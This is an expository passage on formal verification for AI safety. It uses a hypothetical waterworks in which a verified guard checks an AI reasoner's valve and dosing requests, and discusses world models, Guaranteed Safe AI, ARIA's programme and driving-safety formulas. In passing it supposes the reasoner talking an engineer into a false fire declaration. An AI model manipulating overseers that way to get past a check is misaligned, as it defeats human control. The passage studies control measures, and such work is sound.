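How far designers should rely on such proofs depends on what they cost. *please measure verification burden* warns that people who assume proofs are cheap may design AI security schemes that nobody can afford, while those who assume they are expensive may leave them out where they would be most useful. The Signal proof shows what is technically possible, but its cost is undisclosed, so it is a poor guide to what such proofs cost.

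The participant who raised objections in 2011 also proposed judging a safeguard by how much it lowers the probability of disaster, since no safeguard is perfect. By that standard, a verified sandbox would be valuable even if nobody found a good definition of N. It would keep the reasoner from bypassing the guard, but would not stop the guard from opening the valve at the wrong time.

Cryptography also suits this kind of work unusually well, because cryptographers have spent decades defining what it means for a message to be secret. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a similar use of Lean and AI agents, in which the specification comes from a published standard. Even with definitions like these to build on, the Signal team spent most of its effort on specifications. The waterworks operators would have to define "safe and normal" without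 any such standard.

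## Proofs about effects in the world

Rule R, "if the valve is open, c is at most 4", mentions only things that the control program records. The operators want the rule because over-chlorinated water could harm people, but a rule such as "nobody in the town falls ill from the water" doesn't refer to anything in the program. Proving that kind of rule requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change things outside the computer, and the proof is reliable only to the extent that the model is accurate.

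The six-case proof already used a small world model, which assumed that a dose of d raises the chlorine level by exactly d and that the level only falls between doses. A proof about illness would also need to model how water moves through the pipes, how much people drink and how the water affects their bodies.

### A bound that fails in the plant

Even a much simpler rule can fail in practice. Suppose the operators want the water leaving the tank never to exceed 4 mg/L. In the model, the chlorine level, c, is the same throughout the tank and in the water leaving it, so R is enough to guarantee this. In the actual tank, however, the dosing pipe enters near the bottom, next to the outlet, and new chlorine stays in the bottom tenth of the water for up to an hour before it mixes with the rest.

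With the valve open and c at 3.0, the reasoner requests "dose 0.5". The guard computes 3.0 + 0.5 = 3.5 and allows the request. The pump adds enough chlorine to raise the whole tank by 0.5, but it all stays in a tenth of the water, where the level rises by 5.0. The town gets water at 8.0 mg/L, twice the limit, although the tank's average is 3.5, as the model predicted. A sensor near the top of the tank would show nothing unusual.

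Every step of the proof is correct, but the model had no variable for the chlorine's location, so nobody had to write down the assumption that the chlorine mixes instantly.

Once somebody notices the problem, they can fix it with a more cautious model. Let h be an upper bound on the level anywhere in the tank. A dose of d raises h by 10d, and h returns to c after an hour without dosing. The new guard passes "open" only if h is at most 4. While the valve is open, it passes a dose only if h + 10d is at most 4. The same induction as before shows that the level in the water leaving the tank never exceeds 4.

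This caution slows dosing. If we ignore decay, it now takes seven doses at least an hour apart, instead of one, to raise a fully mixed tank from 3.0 to 3.5 with the valve open. The new proof also depends on assumptions, and it would fail if the chlorine sometimes stayed in the bottom twentieth of the tank.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general framework for such proofs. It has three components.

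- The world model describes how the AI system affects the outside world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model.
- The verifier produces a guarantee, which other people can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

One can verify "The system never requests a dose above 1" without a world model because it relates inputs to outputs, but verifying "Nobody drinks water above 4 mg/L" requires one because it relates inputs to outcomes. The framework requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which the first model of the tank did not do.

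The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier must approve its outputs before they affect anything. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model may be much easier to understand than the AI, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

They rank possible versions of each component by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. The levels in different columns are not equivalent.

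| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models fully audited by experts | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
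| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Rules composed by AI, with every part audited by people | The same search, also using the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Tests that would cover every input if run forever |
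| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Level 6 combined with level 5 |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known bound on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider only the top three verifier levels strong enough for high assurance. R is a level 3 specification, and its six-case proof reaches verifier level 10. But a high level in one column can't make up for a low level in another, and the proof of R did not protect against bad mixing.

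Moon and Varshney's abstract model had to match every step of the code, and a world model is a sound abstraction if it matches the physical system in the same way. If c is the level of all the water in the tank, the first model is not a sound abstraction, because no single value of c describes a tank with a level of 8.0 at the bottom and 3.0 above. Designers can also mix levels of strictness within one system, such as a strict model of the sensors and a looser one of the people.

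### Allowing for more than will happen

The cautious model of the tank is an over-approximation, like the bounds that verifiers use for neural networks. It allows everything the tank might do, along with some things it would never do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way. Nobody can predict exactly what a maintenance worker will do, so the model lists possible behaviours, and the verifier must show that the rule holds for each one.

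If the set is too large, no useful proof is possible, as Seshia and colleagues found with rush-hour traffic. If the model lets a worker enter the pipe at any moment, the guard can never safely open the valve. The operators would have to change the plant, for example by fitting a hatch that locks while the valve is open. The model could then exclude entry through a locked hatch, and the proof would depend on the lock working.

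Some failures are possible but too unlikely to justify shutting down the plant, so the most one can prove is an upper bound on their probability. Suppose the valve has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sticking each time it closes, whatever happened before, and the guard allows at most 50 openings between services. Let V be 0.0001 times the number of closings still possible, or 1 if the valve has stuck.

When r closings remain, V is 0.0001r. After the next one, its average value is at most

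0.0001 × 1 + 0.0001(r − 1) = 0.0001r,

so V never rises on average. V starts at 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005 and equals 1 whenever the valve has stuck. If the chance of sticking were above 0.005, the average of V would have to rise above its starting value, which is impossible. The valve therefore has at most a 0.5% chance of sticking between services, and this holds whenever the reasoner chooses to open and close it.

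The figure of 1 in 10,000 is part of the world model, and the bound fails if valves stick more often in freezing weather. Dalrymple and colleagues propose allowing for errors in the model too. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, given that it has been right so far, a rule proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.0001 and one step a minute, this guarantees 87% for a day but only 36% for a week. These figures are pessimistic because they count every error in the model as a violation of the rule. One response is to approve the system for a short period and verify it again before the next. However, somebody has to estimate ε from past experience, which may not include the situation in which the model fails.

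Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong, as Fulton and Platzer did with their simulated car, and keeping a trustworthy backup ready to take over. At the waterworks, the monitor would need a sensor near the outlet.

### World models learned from data

For complicated systems, people may be unable to write the whole world model by hand. Language models could write it as a probabilistic program, which experts can then read and correct. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the framework, has proposed another option, a "cautious scientist AI" that would infer many possible theories of the world from data and estimate how probable each one is, instead of committing to the theory that fits best.

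Suppose such a system considers two theories of the tank. It assigns 95% probability to the theory that chlorine mixes at once and 5% to the theory that it stays at the bottom for a while. The dose of 0.5 is harmless under the first theory but breaks the limit under the second, so the estimated risk is 5%. A guard that refused anything with an estimated risk above 1% would block the dose, even though it is safe under the more probable theory.

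Calculating these probabilities exactly usually takes far too much computation. Bengio's approach trains a neural network to approximate them, and the approximation should improve with more training. That doesn't establish how accurate the network is at any given time, though Dalrymple and colleagues say sampling could help estimate its error. The method is also limited to theories it can represent. If none of them allowed for uneven mixing, the estimated risk of the dose would be zero.

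### The claim that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that building machines that provably meet human requirements is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI). They expect AGI to eventually surpass the best humans at tasks such as hacking and persuasion. Their argument has five main premises.

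1. However intelligent a system is, it cannot prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible.
2. A small, reliable program can check a proof, even one that only an AI could have found.
3. People can model physical, digital and social systems precisely, and define exact limits on what may happen in them.
4. AI will soon be able to write the necessary code and proofs quickly and at scale.
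5. If there is no proof that a system is safe, malicious AGIs will very likely find its weaknesses and exploit them.

On this basis, Tegmark and Omohundro want computer chips to run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware would also check physical actions before allowing them. A terrorist group trying to release an engineered virus would be blocked at several points, because the AI designing the virus, the chips running that AI, the machine making the DNA and the drones spreading the virus would not work without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by AI chips and the factories that make them. They expect that the AI programs in use would generally not be neural networks, because other AI systems would have turned what neural networks learn into ordinary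 code that people can verify.

The first two premises are sound if the checker and its axioms are. AI agents have since written millions of lines of checked proof, which supports the fourth. The third is the weakest. In the first model of the waterworks, it was provably impossible for the town to get water above 4 mg/L.

Omohundro has defended the fifth premise online with Gödel's completeness theorem, which he says shows that any safety property a system really has must have a formal proof. But the theorem guarantees a proof from given axioms only for statements that are true in every mathematical structure satisfying those axioms. Undecidability implies that some safe programs have no proof of safety from the axioms people accept. For a physical system, the axioms include the world model, and a proof from false axioms may establish nothing about the system.

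If "guarantee" means a mathematical proof, then almost by definition only proof can provide one, but that doesn't show that nothing else could keep an AGI under control. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, is more modest. It presents its approach as one part of a portfolio and acknowledges that there may be other ways to get quantitative guarantees.

### Dickson's objections

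In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that these proposals will not soon produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified properties of its onboard software, but nobody had a proof that the rover would land safely.

His first objection is that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules from which to prove things. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, which was about the limit of what they could do then. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person is far out of reach.

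Omohundro replied that known physics already covers everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have reliable simplified models for designing safe systems. Another participant objected that nobody could work out how water freezes from fundamental physics alone. Both points can be true, because even with complete fundamental laws, the waterworks would still need measurements and approximations to build a usable model of its tank.

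Approximate models can nevertheless make things much safer. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good reason to build models, but engineers achieved it without proving that the bridges would stay up.

Omohundro also says that critics have misunderstood the proposal for DNA machines. In his account, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes no others. This version is much more realistic because it relies on the board's judgement of which sequences are safe, not on a difficult proof that would need a model of the human body. But Dickson had reason to read the papers more broadly. *Provably safe systems* describes AI that would produce only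 designs "provably safe for humans", and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a world model linking molecular structure to disease.

Missing data is the next problem. Even a perfect model needs to know the current state of the world. Dickson points to a project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Omohundro's answer is that a proof doesn't always have to simulate a system from its exact starting state. His example is a weight on a spring, with mass m, position x and velocity v, which obeys

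m dv/dt = −kx.

The energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, because its rate of change is v(m dv/dt + kx) = 0. Since ½kx² can't exceed E, the weight never moves further than √(2E/k) from the centre. Calculating this bound requires an upper limit on the energy, but not the exact position and velocity. Similarly, the proof of R holds for any starting level as long as the valve is closed.

This answers the objection for systems that have such an invariant, and engineers can often design machines to have one. Nobody knows of a comparable quantity for a human brain. If a motor that the model leaves out pushes the weight, the weight's energy can grow and the bound fails.

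Dalrymple and colleagues answer doubts about world models more generally, arguing that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is not entirely convincing, because a safety proof must cover every route to disaster, while an attacker needs to understand only one.

Dickson's third objection is that a proof about a model doesn't show that the machine someone actually uses matches the model. A buyer could check every line of a proof about a DNA machine and still not know whether the machine in the laboratory follows the design. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has even less chance of finding out. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need thorough and continuous physical inspection.

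Tegmark and Omohundro propose special hardware. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes sensors that would erase their secret keys if tampered with, so that they could no longer pass as genuine. This would help against tampering after manufacture, but someone would still have to check that the factory built the sensor correctly. The operators of the waterworks are relatively well placed because they own the plant and can inspect the valve themselves.

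In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker complains that the framework has only "moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the world model matches reality. He would prefer people to study the possible threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. This is an advantage, but only for assumptions that somebody has noticed. The waterworks operators, for example, could have published their whole first model without mentioning mixing.

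### Britain's attempt to build it

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and Bengio joined as scientific director. The programme originally aimed to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that would check whether other AI systems were safe to use in critical settings. When Bengio joined, t3n's *Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren* described gatekeepers as purely hypothetical.

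In April 2025 the programme had nine teams working on safety guarantees for particular uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project, SAGEflex, involves AI agents that coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Its plans include safety specifications, test problems and a software platform.

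The programme had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow, but Dalrymple stopped the selection later that year, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway.

The programme's current director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she says that the £18 million set aside for this work has gone to a general toolkit for modelling and verification. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

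The toolkit is meant to give AI agents and human experts a common language for world models, including models of systems that mix software, physical processes and chance. It should also handle unknown probabilities and store certificates that work like V in the valve example. In May 2026 the programme was still aiming to deliver the definition of this language. Ammann also lists Dickson's third objection as an open problem, because people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them.

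The first applications are in cybersecurity, where specifications depend less on models of people and nature. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use in place of dedicated wires. At the waterworks, such a firewall could block strangers' requests to the guard. It would not have stopped the dose that reached the town at 8 mg/L, because that request came from the reasoner and the guard approved it.

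## Defining "safe and normal"

The waterworks rule is that the guard never opens the supply valve unless N is true. The proof of this rule works for any formula N, so the operators still have to choose one that captures "conditions are safe and normal". In *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (2000), Harper observed that formal methods help developers define a system but don't help them decide which system to define.

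### What the two words mean

"Safe" refers to the consequences of an action. The same tank can be safe to drain but unsafe to drink from, so operators have to ask whether it is safe to open the valve now, not whether the plant is safe in general.

"Normal" is more ambiguous. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013), which presents a theory of how people pick out causes, distinguishes a descriptive sense of the word, meaning average or most common, from a prescriptive sense, meaning conforming to a norm. Norms include morals, laws, company policies and the way a heart or a car engine is supposed to work. At the waterworks, "normal" could therefore mean frequent, as designed, or as it ought to be, and a condition can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others.

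- A drain has leaked every day for six years. The leak is frequent, but nobody designed it.
- A standby pump starts during a power cut, about once in five years. It is working as designed, but this is not frequent.
- The town's original pipes were made of lead. Water ran through them every day, just as the engineers intended, but it ought not to have done.

People easily confuse one sense of "normal" with another. Halpern and Hitchcock mention the teachers who made left-handed pupils write with their right hands, as if everyone should do what most people do. A guard that learned "normal" from the plant's records would make a similar mistake. It would treat the leak as normal and would not open the valve when the standby pump started.

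The operators add "normal" to "safe" because they can't check safety directly. They can't list every danger, but years of uneventful operation are some evidence that a state is harmless. This evidence is weakest for slow harms, such as lead poisoning, which can go on for years before anyone connects them with the water.

### The circularity

Suppose the operators define N as "opening the valve now would harm nobody". The theorem is then that the valve opens only when opening it would harm nobody. This is what they want, and it is no harder to prove than the theorem for any other N.

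But nobody knows how to build that guard. To evaluate N, it would have to predict every way opening the valve might hurt someone. The operators wanted a proof because they could not be sure that the reasoner would predict these harms correctly, and now the guard has to do so instead.

In practice, a program P has to stand in for N, and the theorem about the code is only that the valve never opens unless P returns "true". Someone must also use a world model to show that opening the valve is harmless whenever P returns "true". If P is a second language model that judges each request, the theorem still holds, but the town's safety again depends on a general reasoner's judgement.

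P can work without returning "true" in every safe state, as long as it returns "false" in every unsafe one. For chlorine, the condition "c is at most 4" is enough if the tank is well mixed. It is easy to check, though it rejects some harmless water. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, treat a car's automated emergency braking in a similar way. Engineers identify a set S of states that they know to be safe, and then prove that braking from a state in S always leads to a state in S. The proof uses only S, so it doesn't require a definition of "safe". The waterworks needs a set like this for every danger.

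### Four drafts of the condition

The operators start with N₁, "c is at most 4". Then a dry-cleaning solvent seeps into one of the wells. Nobody measures solvents, and the chlorine level is 1.0, so the guard opens the valve.

The operators replace it with N₂, "all 40 listed readings are within their limits". The list now includes solvents, nitrate, acidity, cloudiness and pressure. Then a worker climbs into the supply main to inspect a weld. All 40 readings are within their limits, so the guard opens the valve. The operators add a switch for the maintenance crew to set, but a month later somebody leaves a hose connecting the main to a drum of cleaning fluid. Each addition covers only a danger that somebody has already thought of.

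N₂ also checks each reading separately. Chlorine disinfects more slowly in alkaline water, so a low but permitted chlorine level and a high but permitted pH can together leave the water poorly disinfected.

The third draft, N₃, is "N₂ is true, and nothing else has happened that would make opening dangerous". It covers the worker, the hose and everything that nobody has thought of, so it comes much closer to what the operators mean, but no program can check it. Suppose the control program records the same data on two mornings, but on one of them a worker is in the pipe. N₃ is false on that morning and true on the other. A program that computes its answer from the data must give the same answer both times, so it is wrong once. A motion sensor in the pipe would distinguish these two mornings, but some other pair would almost certainly still produce identical data.

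N₄ reverses the presumption. Engineers list approved states, defined by ranges of readings, a locked hatch and a signed-off maintenance log, and the guard opens the valve only in those states. It refuses anything new that shows up in the data, whether or not anybody foresaw it. This can fail if a warehouse catches fire one night while the valve is closed so the tank can refill. The fire engines draw on the hydrants, and the pressure in the mains falls below anything on the list. The reasoner requests "open", the guard refuses, and the hydrants run dry.

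N₁ and N₂ let the valve open when it should have stayed closed. N₄ fails because the operators assumed a closed valve does no harm. Emergencies are abnormal almost by definition, and in some of them people need water more than on any approved day. Rueß and Burton make a similar point about emergency braking, which exists to prevent accidents but can cause severe harm at the wrong moment.

### Wrongly permitting and wrongly refusing

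With the same instruments, a stricter N can reduce harmful openings only by refusing more requests, some of them harmless. How strict N should be depends on how bad a harmful opening is compared with refusing a harmless request.

Let p be the probability, given everything the guard can observe, that opening the valve would do harm. Let A be the cost of that harm, and B the cost of keeping the valve closed when opening it would have been harmless. Opening has the lower expected cost if

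pA < (1 − p)B, or equivalently p < B/(A + B).

On an ordinary night the pipes hold enough water for several hours, so refusing does little harm. If A = 1,000 and B = 1, the guard should open the valve only if p is below about 0.1%. During the fire, B might be 500, which raises the threshold to about 33%. If p is 1%, the guard should refuse on the ordinary night and open the valve during the fire, even though the water and the evidence about it are the same. A condition based only on the water would therefore give the wrong answer in one of the two cases.

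The harm from refusing to act is also easy to underestimate. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action while Waymo's robotaxis were on the streets. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Fortune (2025) explains that autonomous vehicles usually stop when their software is uncertain. This causes little disruption when one car does it on a quiet street, but much more when many cars do it at once during an emergency.

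### Why the list has no end

The computer scientist John McCarthy ran into the difficulty with N₂ when he tried to express common-sense knowledge in logic, and he called it the qualification problem. A complete rule for crossing a river in a rowboat would have to mention that the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and compatible with each other, and a reader could still think of another requirement.

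*Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of McCarthy's 1980 paper on circumscription, illustrates this with a puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A solver proposes walking to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out, and then proposes a helicopter. When he hears the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

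McCarthy writes the rule as "a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it", and then conjectures that nothing prevents it except what the known facts imply. At the waterworks, the rule would be "opening the valve is safe unless something is wrong". If nothing on record implies that something is wrong, the guard concludes that opening the valve is safe.

This differs from ordinary logic, in which a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when one adds more. Here, adding "a worker is in the pipe" removes the conclusion. Halpern and Hitchcock give the standard example, in which someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety can fly, then withdraws the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin. A guard can also withdraw a conclusion, but possibly only after water has entered the pipe.

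According to McCarthy, circumscription works as a rule of inference in a puzzle, because by convention the puzzle mentions everything that matters, but in a real river crossing it yields only a hypothesis. A safety proof that used circumscription would therefore rest on the unproven assumption that nothing else is wrong.

He also doubted that probabilities would help. People settle on the normal interpretation of a situation before they consider sea monsters, so they never assign sea monsters a probability. The figure p in the calculation above has the same weakness, since it reflects only the dangers that somebody thought to include.

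Engineers can change the plant so that the puzzle's convention is closer to the truth. The locking hatch does this for workers in the pipe, and a one-way valve would do it for hoses that might feed something into the main. The list of remaining dangers is shorter, though still incomplete, and the operators no longer need to foresee every reason someone might climb into the pipe.

### Words that nobody has finished defining

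Even complete knowledge of the plant would not always settle whether conditions are normal. Suppose an engineer adds a harmless dye to trace a leak, and the town's water turns pale green. People who know all the relevant facts could still disagree about whether this is normal.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this feature of language open texture in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". He asked what people should say about an animal that looked like a cat but grew gigantic, or came back to life after dying. Nobody has settled whether "cat" applies to such a creature. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People can make "heap" less vague by agreeing on a number of grains, but they cannot define a word for things in the world so fully that no unforeseen case could raise a doubt.

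The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. In 1958 he had discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart explained that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so have not fully decided what they want. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have weighed quiet against children's pleasure in an electric toy car. The legal scholar Lon Fuller replied that purpose matters even when the word plainly fits. He asked whether the rule would keep out a working army truck that local people wanted to put on a pedestal as a war memorial.

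Courts deal with such cases as they arise. A guard can similarly refer doubtful cases to an engineer, but it has to detect them first. If colour is not among the 40 readings, N₂ is true of the green water and nothing marks the case as doubtful. N₄ rules out green water if the plant measures colour, because green water is not on the approved list.

Hart also described the alternative of fixing a word's meaning in advance and applying it whatever happens. This makes the rule predictable, but it means deciding some future cases blindly. Any formula for N does the same. More sensors can help with the qualification problem, but someone with the authority to do so has to decide the case of the green water.

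### Operational design domains

Makers of self-driving vehicles also need a checkable version of "normal", which they call the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines it as the operating conditions in which a driving system is specifically designed to function, so "normal" here means "as designed". ASAM, a standards body, gives the examples of a shuttle that follows fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system that drives only on dry, four-lane divided roads. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* summarises an international standard that sets out a taxonomy and a format for writing down such conditions.

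Under guidance from the University of York, developers must then show that the vehicle operates safely within the conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by reaching what the guidance calls a minimum risk condition. If developers can't show that the vehicle is safe enough within the conditions, they may have to narrow the conditions. This approach avoids the circularity because developers define the conditions before arguing that the vehicle is safe within them.

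An operational design domain works only if it has a measurable boundary. The glossary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a system for slow traffic on motorways "under fair weather conditions and optimal road maintenance conditions". "Fair" and "optimal" need defining just as "normal" does. The entry makes "optimal" more specific by mentioning good lane markings and the absence of construction work, but someone still has to specify how worn a lane marking can be and still count as good.

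A numerical limit can also be set on the wrong quantity. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports the recall of 3,791 robotaxis whose software might let them slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. One had entered a flooded road in San Antonio during severe weather. A limit on rainfall would not have limited the depth of water the taxis could enter, because a road can stay flooded after the rain stops. Waymo tightened its weather limits while it worked on further software safeguards. Tighter limits probably make the taxis refuse some trips that would have been safe.

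Waymo later recalled its taxis again because they might drive in closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. California barred them from its freeways after several had entered active construction zones. Construction work was foreseeable, since it is one of the few conditions that the glossary's short example names explicitly, but a vehicle must also recognise that it has reached a construction zone.

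The international standard treats the highest level of driving automation, a vehicle that can drive anywhere, as having an unlimited domain, so there is no boundary to check. Rueß and Burton use the term "open context" for an environment that nobody can specify fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions, and they add that it can change after the design is finished. A general reasoner is in much the same position, because people want to use it for tasks they have not thought of yet. The waterworks is more manageable because the valve has a limited range of pressures, flows and temperatures, so the operators can define a domain for it even though the reasoner may face any problem.

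### A formula for a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) goes further and replaces "safe" with formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at the company Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow from it. They point out that a car in the middle of a busy motorway has no such action, because the cars around it could always swerve into it, so a car that had to avoid this situation could not drive in normal traffic.

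They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident and allows for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They start from the legal duty to take "reasonable care", whose meaning courts work out case by case. RSS turns one interpretation of this duty into mathematics. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach as breaking safety down into "concrete and checkable conditions".

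The simplest condition is the distance to the car in front. Let v be the rear car's speed and w the front car's speed. The model has four assumptions.

- The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to respond.
- During that time it accelerates by at most a.
- After that it brakes by at least b.
- The front car never brakes by more than B, where B is greater than b.

In the worst case, the rear car travels vρ + ½aρ² while responding. Its speed is then v + aρ, so it needs another (v + aρ)²/2b to stop. The front car stops after w²/2B. The gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, so the minimum safe distance is

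d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B,

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the other values, so the ones here are only for illustration. With ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², we get

d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.125 − 56.25 ≈ 79 metres.

When the distance falls below d, the rear car must respond properly. It may accelerate by no more than a for ρ seconds, and must then brake by at least b until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction over time. While the distance is safe, the car has room to stop. If the distance becomes unsafe, the proper response uses that room to prevent a collision until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not start again until the distance is safe.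 *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in the formal verification of RSS, expresses the same idea as the invariant that the cars always keep enough distance to stop before colliding.

The proof assumes that cars never reverse and that the front car never brakes harder than B. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops after 45 metres instead of 56.25, and a car following at 79 metres may hit it. A higher B covers more cases but requires a longer gap.

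| Assumed limit on the front car's braking | Safe distance at 108 km/h |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 60 m |
| 8 m/s² | 79 m |
| 10 m/s² | 90 m |
| No limit | 135 m |

With no limit, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as stationary, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not then flow normally. Choosing B involves the same trade-off as at the waterworks, because a low B sometimes permits a dangerous gap and a high B often forbids a harmless one.

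A standard from the engineering association IEEE covers how to make such assumptions. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), a set of slides on the draft, contrasts assuming that other road users could jump sideways into the road at any moment with relying on experience of what is "reasonably foreseeable". The standard lists a minimum set of assumptions about other road users for developers to consider, and a recommended practice from IEEE (2024) describes how to choose and validate values for them.

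The word "reasonably" shows that RSS still depends on judgement. People now exercise that judgement when they choose B, before the car is on the road, rather than in the half-second after someone brakes. This is an improvement because regulators can argue about a published number and revise it after an accident. But "reasonably foreseeable" mixes two of the meanings of "normal", what drivers usually do and what they ought to do, and the theorem does not protect against a driver who does neither.

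RSS also depends on conditions that the waterworks doesn't have. Everyone agrees on what a collision is, cars can measure distances and speeds, and a short formula describes braking. No comparable formula relates the state of a waterworks to everything that might harm a town.

### Writing a condition that a guard can check

The operators can still improve on N₄. A fifth draft, N₅, is true when all of the following hold.

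- Every listed water-quality reading exists, is less than five minutes old and is within its range.
- The pipe hatch is locked and no maintenance permit is open.
- Flow and pressure are within their approved ranges, or the duty engineer has declared a fire.

In every other state, N₅ is false.

A checkable condition needs a truth value in every state, so N₅ requires each reading to exist. If a sensor sends nothing, "c is at most 4" has no value, and a carelessly written program might treat the missing number as zero and open the valve. "Every reading from the last five minutes is within its range" has a subtler fault, because it is vacuously true when there have been no readings.

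The terms also have to be measurable. Every term in N₅ refers to an instrument or to something a person has recorded. The engineer makes the hard judgement of whether there is a fire, and the guard checks only that the engineer has declared one. The proof can't show that there is a fire, or that the reasoner didn't talk the engineer into declaring it.

Finally, the operators have to state a fallback for when N₅ is false. A reasonable start is to refuse to open a closed valve and to alert the engineer, who can then declare a fire if awake. The operators must decide separately what to do about a valve that is already open. The guard keeps R true by refusing requests, but it can't keep N₅ true that way, because a reading can go out of range without any request. At most, the designers can prove that the control program orders the valve to close within a fixed time after N₅ becomes false.

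Closing is not always right. The valve should probably close at once if somebody forces the hatch open, but it should probably stay open if a cloudiness sensor fails during a fire. The operators therefore need a fallback for each part of N₅, and a rule for when two fallbacks conflict. The designers can prove that the control program carries out these choices, but the operators have to decide beforehand which mistakes would be worse for the town.

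## Deciding whether conditions are safe and normal at a given moment

N₅ requires the pipe hatch to be locked, and the guard checks this by reading a switch on the hatch. If the bolt slides out but misses the frame, the switch still reads "locked". The guard then opens the valve, as its proof allows, while the hatch is unlocked. Even when every term in a condition is measurable, the measurement can be wrong at the moment the guard uses it. A 1993 airliner accident shows how this can happen when the software follows its specification.

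### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. It had three ways to slow down on the runway, and its computers allowed each one only under certain conditions. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes these conditions.

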